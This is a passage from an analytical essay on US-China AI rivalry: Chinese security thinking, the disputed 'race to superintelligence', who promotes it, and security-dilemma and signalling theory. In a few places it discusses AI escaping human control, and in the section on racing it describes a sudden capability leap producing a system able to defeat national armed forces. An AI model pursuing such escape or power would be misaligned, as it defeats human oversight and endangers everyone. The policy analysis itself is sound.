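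The Action Plan defends this by accusing Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for face recognition and surveillance. The administration also rejects global rules for AI, and in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations that the US would accept no centralised control of AI by international bodies. The Chinese complaint therefore fits America's alliances better than its conduct at the UN, where the US has resisted rules more than it has written them. America's allies have not always excluded China either. Britain invited it to the first AI safety summit in 2023, where China signed the declaration.

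Xi Jinping offered an alternative in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. He announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based in the city and started with 29 countries (ul Khaliq, 2026, *China's Xi calls for 'secure, controllable' AI as competition with US grows*). Xi called for open-source AI, human control, respect for different cultures and a larger role for the UN. He also urged countries not to place one country's security above that of others, which is how Beijing usually criticises export controls. Developing countries would get 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years, and 30 countries would get a Chinese AI weather-warning system.

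Supporters consider the offer sincere. In Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026), Luigi Gambardella, who runs the Brussels business association ChinaEU, praised it as a message that AI should be a bridge between countries. State media choose friendly voices, but poorer countries have practical reasons to agree with such supporters. A cheap model they can run on their own computers may be worth more to them than a better American one that Washington can switch off.

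Sceptics can quote Chinese authors who describe openness as a way to gain influence. Liu, in *China's AI Gambit*, recalls that the spread of American internet protocols gave the US "a truly global mechanism of discursive control" and proposes that China gain similar power by exporting AI and its standards. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, compares open-source AI to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside, with the developing world as the countryside. Neither author speaks for the government.

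Geopolitical Monitor's *AI with Chinese Characteristics* makes another sceptical argument, that Beijing could use popular Chinese models to spy on people abroad because Chinese law can make companies hand over users' data. The danger is real for apps that run on a Chinese company's servers, but much smaller for open-weight models that people run privately.

Xi's offer can be useful to poor countries and still serve Chinese power, much as American aid has often served American power. His openness also has limits, since Beijing has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack or were trained on sensitive data. The proposed rule on hacking tools resembles the one Washington applied to Anthropic's models in June.

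### The survival of the Party

Chen put political security first among his six risks. His ministry fears mass-produced argument, and Chen also warned that "hostile forces" could use deepfakes and social media bots to spread rumours, according to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). A year earlier, the ministry had described a "war of cognition" in which AI collects data, analyses the public mood, writes messages and chooses their targets without human help, according to Beijing Review's *Fact Check*.

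Beijing has some evidence that Americans would try this. Reuters reported in 2024 that Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to run a secret campaign on Chinese social media to turn opinion against the government. In 2020 Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, called on free nations to "engage and empower the Chinese people" against the Party. Amodei's proposed coalition would ban AI-powered repression, which the Party could also read as a demand to change how it rules.

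Washington has denied wanting to change China's government. Antony Blinken, Biden's Secretary of State, said in 2022 that the US did not seek to transform China's political system. Trump praises Xi and rarely mentions repression, and his present administration shows little sign of wanting to bring the Party down. But Beijing also has to plan for later presidents, and Pompeo was Secretary of State in Trump's first term.

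Chinese officials often blame foreign forces for protests by Chinese citizens, so the label "hostile forces" can include a petitioner with an ordinary complaint about a local official. When Americans say they must win the AI race because of China's surveillance, Chinese security officials can use that hostility to justify more surveillance.

The Party would have reasons to fear uncontrolled AI even if it had no foreign enemies and its leaders did not believe that AI could wipe out humanity. It does not tolerate rival centres of power, whether churches, unions or very rich businessmen, and an AI system that its operators could no longer control could become one. A model might also show millions of users content that the censors forbid, or help an angry employee attack a power grid.

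Official documents do show some concern about control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing worry in a Chinese standards roadmap about the abuse of open-source models and people losing control of AI. In Shanghai, Xi compared AI to a powerful horse that needs a rider, according to The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan*.

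Some of Beijing's advisers go further. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who chairs a government committee of experts on AI governance, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others that urged governments to be ready to halt the development of models that show dangerous abilities. In 2025 Tsinghua and other institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to discuss such risks with foreigners. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the association's experts "appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic AI risks".

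But the Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that Chinese leaders are also acutely worried about falling further behind the United States. In Cowhig's translation, Chen calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". An official can follow both principles by building quickly and adding safeguards along the way. Kanchwala reported in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that several Chinese experts recommended this approach in December 2026, when they rejected American calls for a slowdown.

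### Cooperation without trust

Xiao thinks "strategic mutual trust" over AI is unrealistic, but still sees room for limited cooperation. One difficulty is that Western negotiators tend to think rules and transparency build trust gradually, while Chinese diplomats, Xiao writes, more often treat trust as a condition for cooperating at all. They see formal cooperation without trust as not worth the risk. So if an American proposes inspections because the two sides don't trust each other, Beijing may refuse them for the same reason.

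Xiao proposes that the two governments cooperate on tasks that need little trust, such as naming emergency contacts, reporting serious AI accidents to each other and comparing ways of testing models. These steps address a danger described in Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race*, that one country might mistake a malfunction in the other's AI for an attack. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company during a badly planned test. If Chinese officials could call someone in Washington who knew about the test, they would be less likely to retaliate.

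Other Chinese scholars propose similar limits on cooperation. Sun Chenghao of CISS would start outside the military and build on the November 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Cai suggests joint work on testing models and a promise not to use AI to attack hospitals, power grids or nuclear plants, but expects no early cooperation on advanced chips, training data or the core abilities of models. Both recommend steps that don't require either side to give up much, which makes the proposals realistic but means they would do little to slow the growth of AI capabilities.

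Xiao criticises Beijing as well as Washington. Washington asks for talks on shared risks while adding sanctions, and Xiao would like it to avoid new restrictions just before a meeting. China asks for serious technical talks, but by September it had not said publicly what it wanted from them.

### What Chinese writing can show

Nobody outside the leadership knows what Xi privately thinks about AI, and censorship limits what everyone else in China can publish. Public statements are also tailored to their audiences. Guo gives official positions to foreign reporters, and the Global Times often writes to provoke. Xiao writes in English for Americans, and Tsinghua wants to keep talking to them. Tsinghua's CISS has held 14 rounds of unofficial AI talks with the Brookings Institution since 2019. Scholars in that position may sound more interested in cooperation than the officials who set policy.

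Chen's article is better evidence because he runs a powerful ministry and wrote in Chinese for a magazine that China's internet regulator manages. But he was also arguing for his ministry's importance, and as a spy chief he is naturally inclined to suspect espionage.

Translation adds another problem because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A call for AI *anquan* might be about foreign hackers, forbidden opinions or a model that escapes human control. An American who reads only "AI safety" in the English version could easily think that Beijing shares a worry it has barely mentioned.

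Guo, Chen and Xiao write for different audiences, but all say that the US uses national security as a reason to restrict China's technology, so this suspicion is probably sincere. The fear of losing control of AI appears in Xi's speech, in technical standards and in the work of experts such as Xue. But none of Chen's six headings is about AI escaping human control, which suggests that the security services care more about who uses AI against the Party than about what AI might do on its own.

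## Are the two countries really racing to superintelligence?

Two countries are in a race if both want the same goal and each goes faster because of the other. The race narrative, the belief that the United States and China are competing to reach superintelligence first, assumes both conditions, but either can be true without the other. OpenAI and Alibaba might both want superintelligence for the profits, and each might work just as fast if the other did not exist. A government might spend heavily on AI because it fears a rival, but put the money into factory robots rather than superintelligence.

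Companies in both countries have announced they want to build superintelligence or something close to it. Their governments have committed to much less, so a race between companies is easier to demonstrate than a race between states.

### What the United States is aiming at

The clearest official call for a race came in late 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb.

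The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the plan's next sentence, which promises the rewards to whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem". That is a contest for customers and technical standards, and a country could win it without building superintelligence. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, has similarly defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, thinks events have already disproved the claim that AGI is close, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

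Statements from 2026 are more urgent but no clearer about the goal. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" could refer to almost any kind of AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said of military AI that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend). The term "super intelligence" in the November chip rule is just as vague. The H200 sales are also evidence against a race, because a government racing China to superintelligence would be very unlikely to allow them.

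American companies are much more explicit about pursuing superintelligence. Sam Altman has written that OpenAI is turning its aim to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", and Meta has set up a laboratory to pursue it (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). These companies clearly meet the first condition for a race. Whether they meet the second is doubtful, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete with one another if Chinese AI disappeared tomorrow. Chinese competition probably does more to win them political support, such as faster permits for data centres and fewer rules, than to drive their pursuit of superintelligence.

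### What China is aiming at

China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through every industry, mainly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but sets no target. That phrase is milder in Chinese, because the usual term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". The state's economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity, which made countries richer over decades but didn't give the first country to use them control of the world.

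Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal is not AGI. Writing in The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. China has so few advanced chips that a serious state programme would probably have to pool the country's compute, and Beijing has not done so.

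Spending seems to support this view. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI start-ups, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. However, that comparison leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance, which can fund AI from their other businesses. Amadori and colleagues also point to a Chinese announcement of 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI and robotics, though some of that will go to robots unrelated to superintelligence.

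There is also evidence that China is pursuing AGI. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, agree that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, but say it has "by no means de-emphasized" AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all want to build it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI the company's primary objective, and in September 2025 he described superintelligence as the goal beyond it. Beijing has reportedly warned leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States in case they reveal secrets or are detained.

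Some Chinese scientists also expect to reach AGI by another route. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will produce AGI and thinks AI needs a body to act in the physical world. An American who looks only for giant data centres could therefore overlook a Chinese AGI project built around robots.

It is also hard to tell what China has chosen from what it has been forced to do. Chan attributes China's emphasis on efficiency and adoption to both Beijing's policy and the constraints on Chinese companies. With a sixteenth of the United States' compute, China would be foolish to announce a race to build the largest models, whatever its leaders wanted. So its present restraint is only weak evidence of what Beijing would do if it had plenty of chips.

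The second condition is easier to establish for China. American export controls have clearly made Beijing push harder to develop its own chips. But Beijing's declared aim is to stop depending on the United States, which it could want even if nobody believed in superintelligence.

### Did the race begin as a fiction?

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a US-China race for global dominance through AI began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. Both countries would have to be racing for the story to be true, but he finds that the strong version of it comes almost entirely from people connected to the United States. He doesn't deny that the two countries compete in AI, but he thinks the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

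In 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. An official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. But American fears had some basis, because in 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

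Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) updated the argument in October in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They find that China does not obviously talk or act, "at any rate in public", as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also see American policy as inconsistent because of the sales of H200 chips to China. If the United States nevertheless provoked a race, they argue, it might lose, start a war that could turn nuclear, or help create an AI that nobody can control.

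They also argue that neither country yet has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. That is still true, but the difference is shrinking as both governments begin to extend export controls from chips to AI itself.

Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under President Biden, doubts that there is a single race to win. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he separates the contest to build the best models from contests over computing infrastructure, worldwide adoption, and AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one doesn't guarantee a lead in the others. Kahl expects an "asymmetric" outcome in which American companies stay ahead in the most advanced services, while Chinese companies sell cheaper AI around the world and put more of it into machines. This describes 2026 well, but one of the contests could still be a race to superintelligence. If superintelligence gave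 its owner a decisive advantage, winning that race would also decide the other contests.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that the AI race has a finish line. Knowledge about AI leaks quickly, they point out, so when the leader speeds up, its rivals do too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own. The main exception would be AI that improves itself so quickly that followers can never catch up. Arbel and Tokson doubt this will happen, because research usually brings diminishing returns and AI still needs chips and electricity, but nobody can settle the question yet. Getting to superintelligence first would bring less of an advantage if such runaway self-improvement is unlikely.

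The best reply to all these critics is to judge China by what its companies build rather than by what Beijing says. Their models are only six or seven months behind the American frontier, and a country can hardly stay that close by accident. *AI and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. Beijing could also change its mind quickly, and it would start with several strong labs and a lot of talent.

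But following closely is cheaper than leading, especially with distillation, and Chinese companies have good commercial reasons to do it. Their models are evidence that they want to compete, but not that the Chinese state has decided to try to reach superintelligence first. The two countries are competing in AI, and American companies are racing one another towards superintelligence. The two governments may also be racing each other to superintelligence, but this has not been established.

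### Who promotes the race

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, examines who promotes the race narrative. Co-author Yi-Ling Liu drew on the paper for the Transformer article, which describes how companies have used fear of China when lobbying Washington.

| Company | What it told Americans about China | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2017 | China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
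| Facebook (now Meta), 2018 | Limits on technologies such as face recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead | Lighter regulation |
| Scale AI | China was spending three times as much on AI as the US | A larger Pentagon budget for AI |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | A California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill |
| OpenAI, 2025 | China came up more than 30 times in its advice on the Action Plan | Data centres, government customers, looser copyright rules |

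Anthropic and Nvidia both want the United States to win, but Anthropic would deny China advanced chips and Nvidia would sell them. People can therefore use the race narrative to argue for almost any policy. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," said Samm Sacks of the think tank New America.

A company that profits from a claim may still be right, and Liu accepts that some of the promoters believe what they say. Not all the promoters are companies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds that "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies' work advances the country's values and interests, was among the shared assumptions at Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. Liu also says that think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy influenced Biden's chip controls. The article discloses that this foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's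 main funder.

### How the story could come true

Arbel and Tokson call the belief in an AI race a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. Suppose Beijing has no plan to race, but Washington announces that it must win a race for global dominance. Chinese officials who want more money for frontier AI can now quote the Americans, and their colleagues who want safety rules look naive. Beijing spends more, and people in Washington who believed in the race cite the spending as proof.

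There is a little evidence that the first step has happened. Sacks was at China's main AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. That is one person's account, and it doesn't show that Beijing changed any policy as a result.

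A mistaken belief that a rival was ahead has helped to start an arms race before. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 American intelligence knew that the Soviets had only a handful, but the United States went on to build about a thousand. The Soviet Union had caught up by the end of the decade, partly in response to the American build-up and partly because its leadership had been humiliated in the Cuban missile crisis.

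In AI, the clearest signs of such a change would be a Chinese state programme that pooled compute from several companies, or a national plan that set a target date for AGI. Growth in Chinese chipmaking would be weaker evidence, since export controls already give Beijing a reason to make more chips.

### What the race does to rules at home

The race narrative may have affected American regulation more than it has affected China. Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri argues that this belief makes sense only if a lead gained through deregulation lasts, rules slow companies down a lot, and the extra speed makes the country safer than the rules would have.

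The first assumption is weak, though not for the reason Abiri gives. Abiri cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months. Measured in time, however, the American lead has lasted for years, though it has stayed fairly short. A lead of six or seven months leaves time for some safety testing. If every new American model had to spend four extra weeks in testing, and its maker could work on the next one in the meantime, the lead would shrink only once, by about four weeks, or by less if Chinese labs were waiting to copy the model.

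On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research on this concerns environmental rules, which have generally had small effects on competitiveness. AI rules could be more expensive, especially if each state wrote its own, so the industry's complaint about a patchwork of laws is worth addressing. But China requires companies to register algorithms and censor their models, and its labs have stayed close to the frontier.

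The third assumption fails if the main danger comes from the technology itself. A model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon threatens Americans even if an American company built it first. Racing could still make sense if China were about to gain a decisive advantage, but supporters of racing would need to show that China is seeking such an advantage and could gain it.

Politicians often use the race narrative to justify decisions they have already made. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks then said that R1 had shown the president was right. But Trump had promised during the 2024 campaign to revoke the order, so R1 can't have been the reason.

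The argument that the United States must beat China doesn't always block regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. California's governor vetoed the safety bill that Andreessen Horowitz had opposed, but signed a narrower one a year later.

The "mutually" in Abiri's title is harder to support. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe China as strengthening its AI governance in these years. There is no good evidence that Beijing has dismantled safety rules because Washington did, though it may well avoid rules that would slow its companies.

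### What the two publics think

Most Americans don't trust China, but many evidently still believe in international rules, so their distrust doesn't mean they want an unrestrained race. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey on military AI in nine countries, asked 907 Americans to rate their trust in China from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"), and the average was 2.90. On another seven-point scale, Americans in the survey averaged 5.09 in their agreement with statements about the international order, such as that international rules and cooperation help to secure peace.

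Americans also tend to think they are losing. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults in June 2026 which country was more advanced in AI, three times as many chose China as chose the United States, though many were unsure. In a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, clear majorities in 11 countries put China ahead, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Respondents also admired China's abilities more than they trusted the country. The best US models score higher than the best Chinese models on tests, but warnings about falling behind China reach a public that tends to believe it has already happened.

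Even so, many American voters would accept the risk of losing the lead. Change Research, which polls mainly for Democrats, reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of the voters it surveyed in April 2026 chose stricter AI rules even if the US might lose its lead as a result. Respondents had to choose, so some may have sounded more certain than they were. The question also concerned American rules, not an agreement with Beijing.

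Americans' support for cooperation with China depends on what it involves. The Committee of 100, a Chinese American civic group, found in June 2025 that most Americans wanted more cooperation on diplomatic issues and policies that affect both countries, according to The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026). Yet a survey by the think tank American Compass found most Americans sceptical of sharing technology with China. Inspections under an agreement to limit AI could reveal some secrets, and opponents would surely say so, even though the US would not have to hand over any models.

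Chinese opinion of the United States is similarly mixed. In a Carter Center survey of 2,506 people in China, completed on January 1, 2026, 73% saw the US as a threat to China's national security. Of those, 80% were concerned about American economic influence, but only 31% about the influence of political values such as democracy, which greatly worries the Party. China Focus' *Threat and Opportunity* (2026) reports that respondents also counted technological innovation among the areas of greatest mutual interest. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* reports that in a spring 2025 survey, just 17% considered the US a friend, but a majority wanted to combine cooperation with containment.

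These results are weak evidence of how either public would view an AI agreement. The American results concern AI rules at home or relations with China in general, and the Chinese results concern the United States rather than its AI. People in China may also be careful about what they tell a pollster. A more useful survey would describe the same agreement to everyone in both countries, but tell only half of them that inspectors would check whether the other side was complying. The difference in support between the two halves would show how far inspections could overcome public distrust.

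## How does distrust turn into a race?

Two governments that would both rather hold back can still end up racing if each fears that the other won't. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of how this happens. In a security dilemma, what one state does to feel safe makes another feel threatened, so both end up less safe. The dilemma arises because no world government protects states from one another, so each has to protect itself.

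Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a strong navy of its own, the British concluded, largely correctly, that it was aimed at them.

American chip controls have pushed Beijing to make more of its own chips, and Americans who already distrust Beijing can then point to those chips as a reason for tighter controls.

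People often fail to notice when they frighten others. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation that felt threatened by the new NATO treaty should remember the biblical warning that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that reasoning, only an aggressor would object to the treaty, so a Soviet objection proved that the Soviets were aggressive. An American who thinks that only a government with bad plans could object to chip controls makes the same mistake.

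### When the dilemma is worst

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether other states can tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence look alike | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and gain by striking first | A dilemma remains, but peaceful states can be fairly safe |
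| Attack and defence look different | No dilemma, though aggression is possible and peaceful states get some warning | Safest |

A line of forts can't invade anyone, so a state that builds one makes itself safer without threatening its neighbours much. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. The agreement left Japan with little hope of beating the American fleet far from home, and left the Americans without strong bases from which to attack Japan.

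When weapons for attack and defence look alike, a peaceful state can't arm without alarming others. It also loses its best way of judging their intentions, because a frightened rival and an aggressive one buy the same weapons.

Most AI belongs in the table's top row. A model such as Claude Mythos can help repair software or attack it. A data centre that trains a medical model can train a military planning model months later, and it would look the same in satellite photographs both times.

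Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities can't be counted the way planes and missiles can, and that tests of AI are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments could therefore disagree about which is stronger, and both could enter a crisis expecting to win. Secret hacking makes this worse because a government may not know that its rival has already broken into its systems.

Nobody knows yet whether AI will favour attack or defence. Some analysts fear that it will help attackers invent biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile missiles on which nuclear deterrence depends. The political scientist James Fearon thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. But a false belief that attackers have the advantage is dangerous too. Most European leaders held that belief in 1914, and it gave them a reason to strike quickly, even though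 trenches and machine guns in fact favoured defenders.

Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to recognise than military AI in general, because it would need the largest data centres. That would move it to the table's safer bottom row. But companies also use their largest data centres for commercial models. If one of these kept improving until it became superintelligent, there might never be a separate project for a rival to spot.

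### A frightened rival or an aggressive one

The right response to a rival that is arming depends on its motive. If it is afraid, threats will make it arm faster, but reassurance may persuade it to stop. If it wants to dominate its neighbours, concessions will only make it stronger, so firmness is the better policy.

When a government mistakes a frightened rival for an aggressive one, each side's precautions provoke the other's. Jervis called this the spiral model, and the political scientist Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) treats the security dilemma as the model's rational foundation. The opposite mistake can be just as bad. In the 1930s, British leaders remembered how Europe had stumbled into war in 1914, so they treated Hitler as if he had limited grievances they could satisfy. Jervis observes that this policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security,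 but that it "helped destroy Europe".

Much of what China does in AI could be explained by either fear or aggression. It is building a chip industry, which a frightened country would want because Washington keeps cutting off its supply, and which an aggressive country would want for its army. China's treatment of the Uyghurs makes many Americans more inclined to see aggression, though repression at home is uncertain evidence of plans abroad. Chinese officials can find equally ambiguous evidence in American policy.

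A government that can't tell whether its rival is aggressive or frightened can start with measures that make sense in either case. For example, American labs could protect their models better against theft, which would keep the models from an aggressive China without threatening a frightened one. Chip controls are a harder choice because they weaken an aggressive China but alarm a frightened one.

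Having time also helps. Jervis explains that a state that could survive being cheated doesn't have to decide in advance whether to trust its rival. It can hold back, watch what the rival does, and respond. Americans argued about this when deciding whether to rush to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was strong enough to be safe even if the Soviets got the bomb first, while supporters thought that would be catastrophic.

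The United States leads China in AI by probably six or seven months, so it could slow down for two or three months and see whether China did the same. Waiting would be much riskier if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a few weeks decided the outcome.

### How a concession can reveal a government's motives

A promise reveals little about a government's motives, because a government that planned to cheat would make the same promise. In work published in 2000 and 2005, the political scientist Andrew Kydd showed how a concession that requires a real sacrifice can reveal more. Kydd defines trust as the probability that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

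Yoder and Haynes explain Kydd's reasoning in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020). Suppose two countries deal with each other twice, and each is either trustworthy or an exploiter. If a country makes a concession in the first round and the other side takes advantage, a trustworthy country and an exploiter lose the same amount. But an exploiter that makes a concession also gives up its own chance to take advantage. It therefore loses more by conceding, so some concessions are worth making only for a trustworthy country.

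The concession has to be the right size. An exploiter will also make a very small one, hoping to win the other side's confidence and cheat when more is at stake, while even a trustworthy country won't dare to make a very large one. Kydd argues that a suitable size always exists, however little the two sides trust each other at first.

Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million troops, whatever the West did. A leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have been very unlikely to do that. Over the next few years, many suspicious Americans changed their minds about Soviet intentions.

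Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played a two-round game for money. The computer set each player's payoffs to make them either trustworthy or an exploiter, and told players only the odds that their partner was trustworthy. The researchers varied the first round's stakes from a fifth to twice those of the second round.

Kydd's mechanism worked, in that cooperation was a better sign of trustworthiness when the stakes were high. At the lowest stakes, trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves in the first round, so cooperating revealed little about whether a player was trustworthy. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85%. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating at intermediate stakes.

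But the effect was weaker than Kydd's theory predicts, and initial trust mattered a lot. When players had only a one-in-three chance of meeting a trustworthy partner, pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time, even at moderate stakes. The players were students playing for a dollar, so the results are weak evidence of how Xi Jinping or Donald Trump would behave. But the students knew the exact odds and payoffs, which real leaders never do, so leaders would probably not find reassurance easier.

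*Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) argues that states can safely reveal their motives only when attack and defence look different and neither has the advantage. With AI, attack and defence don't look different, and nobody knows whether either has the advantage. If Montgomery is right, an AI concession big enough to convince a rival of a state's good intentions would also be dangerous to make.

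The gestures Washington and Beijing have made so far required little sacrifice. Their 2024 agreement that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons didn't require either to give up anything it wanted. American sales of H200 chips earn money for Nvidia and the US Treasury, so Beijing can attribute them to greed. A more convincing American concession would be to halt a large training run for two months while Chinese observers watched. A government determined to dominate China would hate to lose the time, but one with a six-month lead would still be ahead afterward.

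Misunderstandings can still undo trust. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) finds that rivals eventually return to cooperation when misperceptions are public, but that private misperceptions can trap them in conflict. Suppose American analysts mistake a Chinese weather-forecasting centre for a secret AI project, and Washington tightens its controls without saying why. Beijing, unaware of the mistake, sees an unprovoked attack on its industry. If Washington had told Beijing what it thought it saw, Beijing could at least have explained what the centre was for.

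### The case that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman assume that whoever builds superintelligence first would gain a decisive advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that if supporters of a race are right about these assumptions, racing is extremely dangerous.

One danger is war. A country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the rival finished. It might use hackers or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to escape this danger:

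- China doesn't understand what superintelligence could do. But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no race to win.
- The United States keeps its project secret, which would be very hard with data centres that use so much power and equipment.
- China thinks it might win. In that case the race is so close that the United States has no spare time to make its system safe.

If China can steal American research, the American lead disappears, but security that stops its spies makes an attack more attractive to China.

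Another danger is losing control of the AI. Slow improvement would give rivals time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in ability. That leap would also leave researchers very little time to learn how to control the new system. If they failed, a system capable of defeating China's armed forces could also defeat America's. A third danger is that the few people who controlled the system could overpower their own country.

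Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start a war over data centres, because both have nuclear weapons, superintelligence still sounds like science fiction to many policymakers, and training a model looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

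The argument is also weak against people who want America to stay moderately ahead and don't expect a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this and say a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

### Two games

Katzke and Futerman think the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. People who think a race is inevitable often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced.

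Jervis calls the trust dilemma a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, that hunter gets a small meal and the others get nothing. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects someone else to leave has good reason to leave too.

The table shows what one country gets in each game. The numbers for the trust dilemma come from Katzke and Futerman, and the prisoner's dilemma is an illustration that changes only one of those numbers.

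| Outcome for one country | Symbol | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries restrain themselves | R | 10 | 10 |
| It races and the other doesn't | T | 2 | 12 |
| Both countries race | P | 1 | 1 |
| It restrains itself and the other races | S | 0 | 0 |

(Katzke and Futerman's own table gives the column player's payoff first. Someone who reads it the usual way round will think that racing alone pays 0 and restraint alone pays 2.)

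In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that expects its rival to hold back gets a payoff of 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If it expects the rival to race, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing pays more in either case, so both countries race and each gets 1, though each would have got 10 if both had held back.

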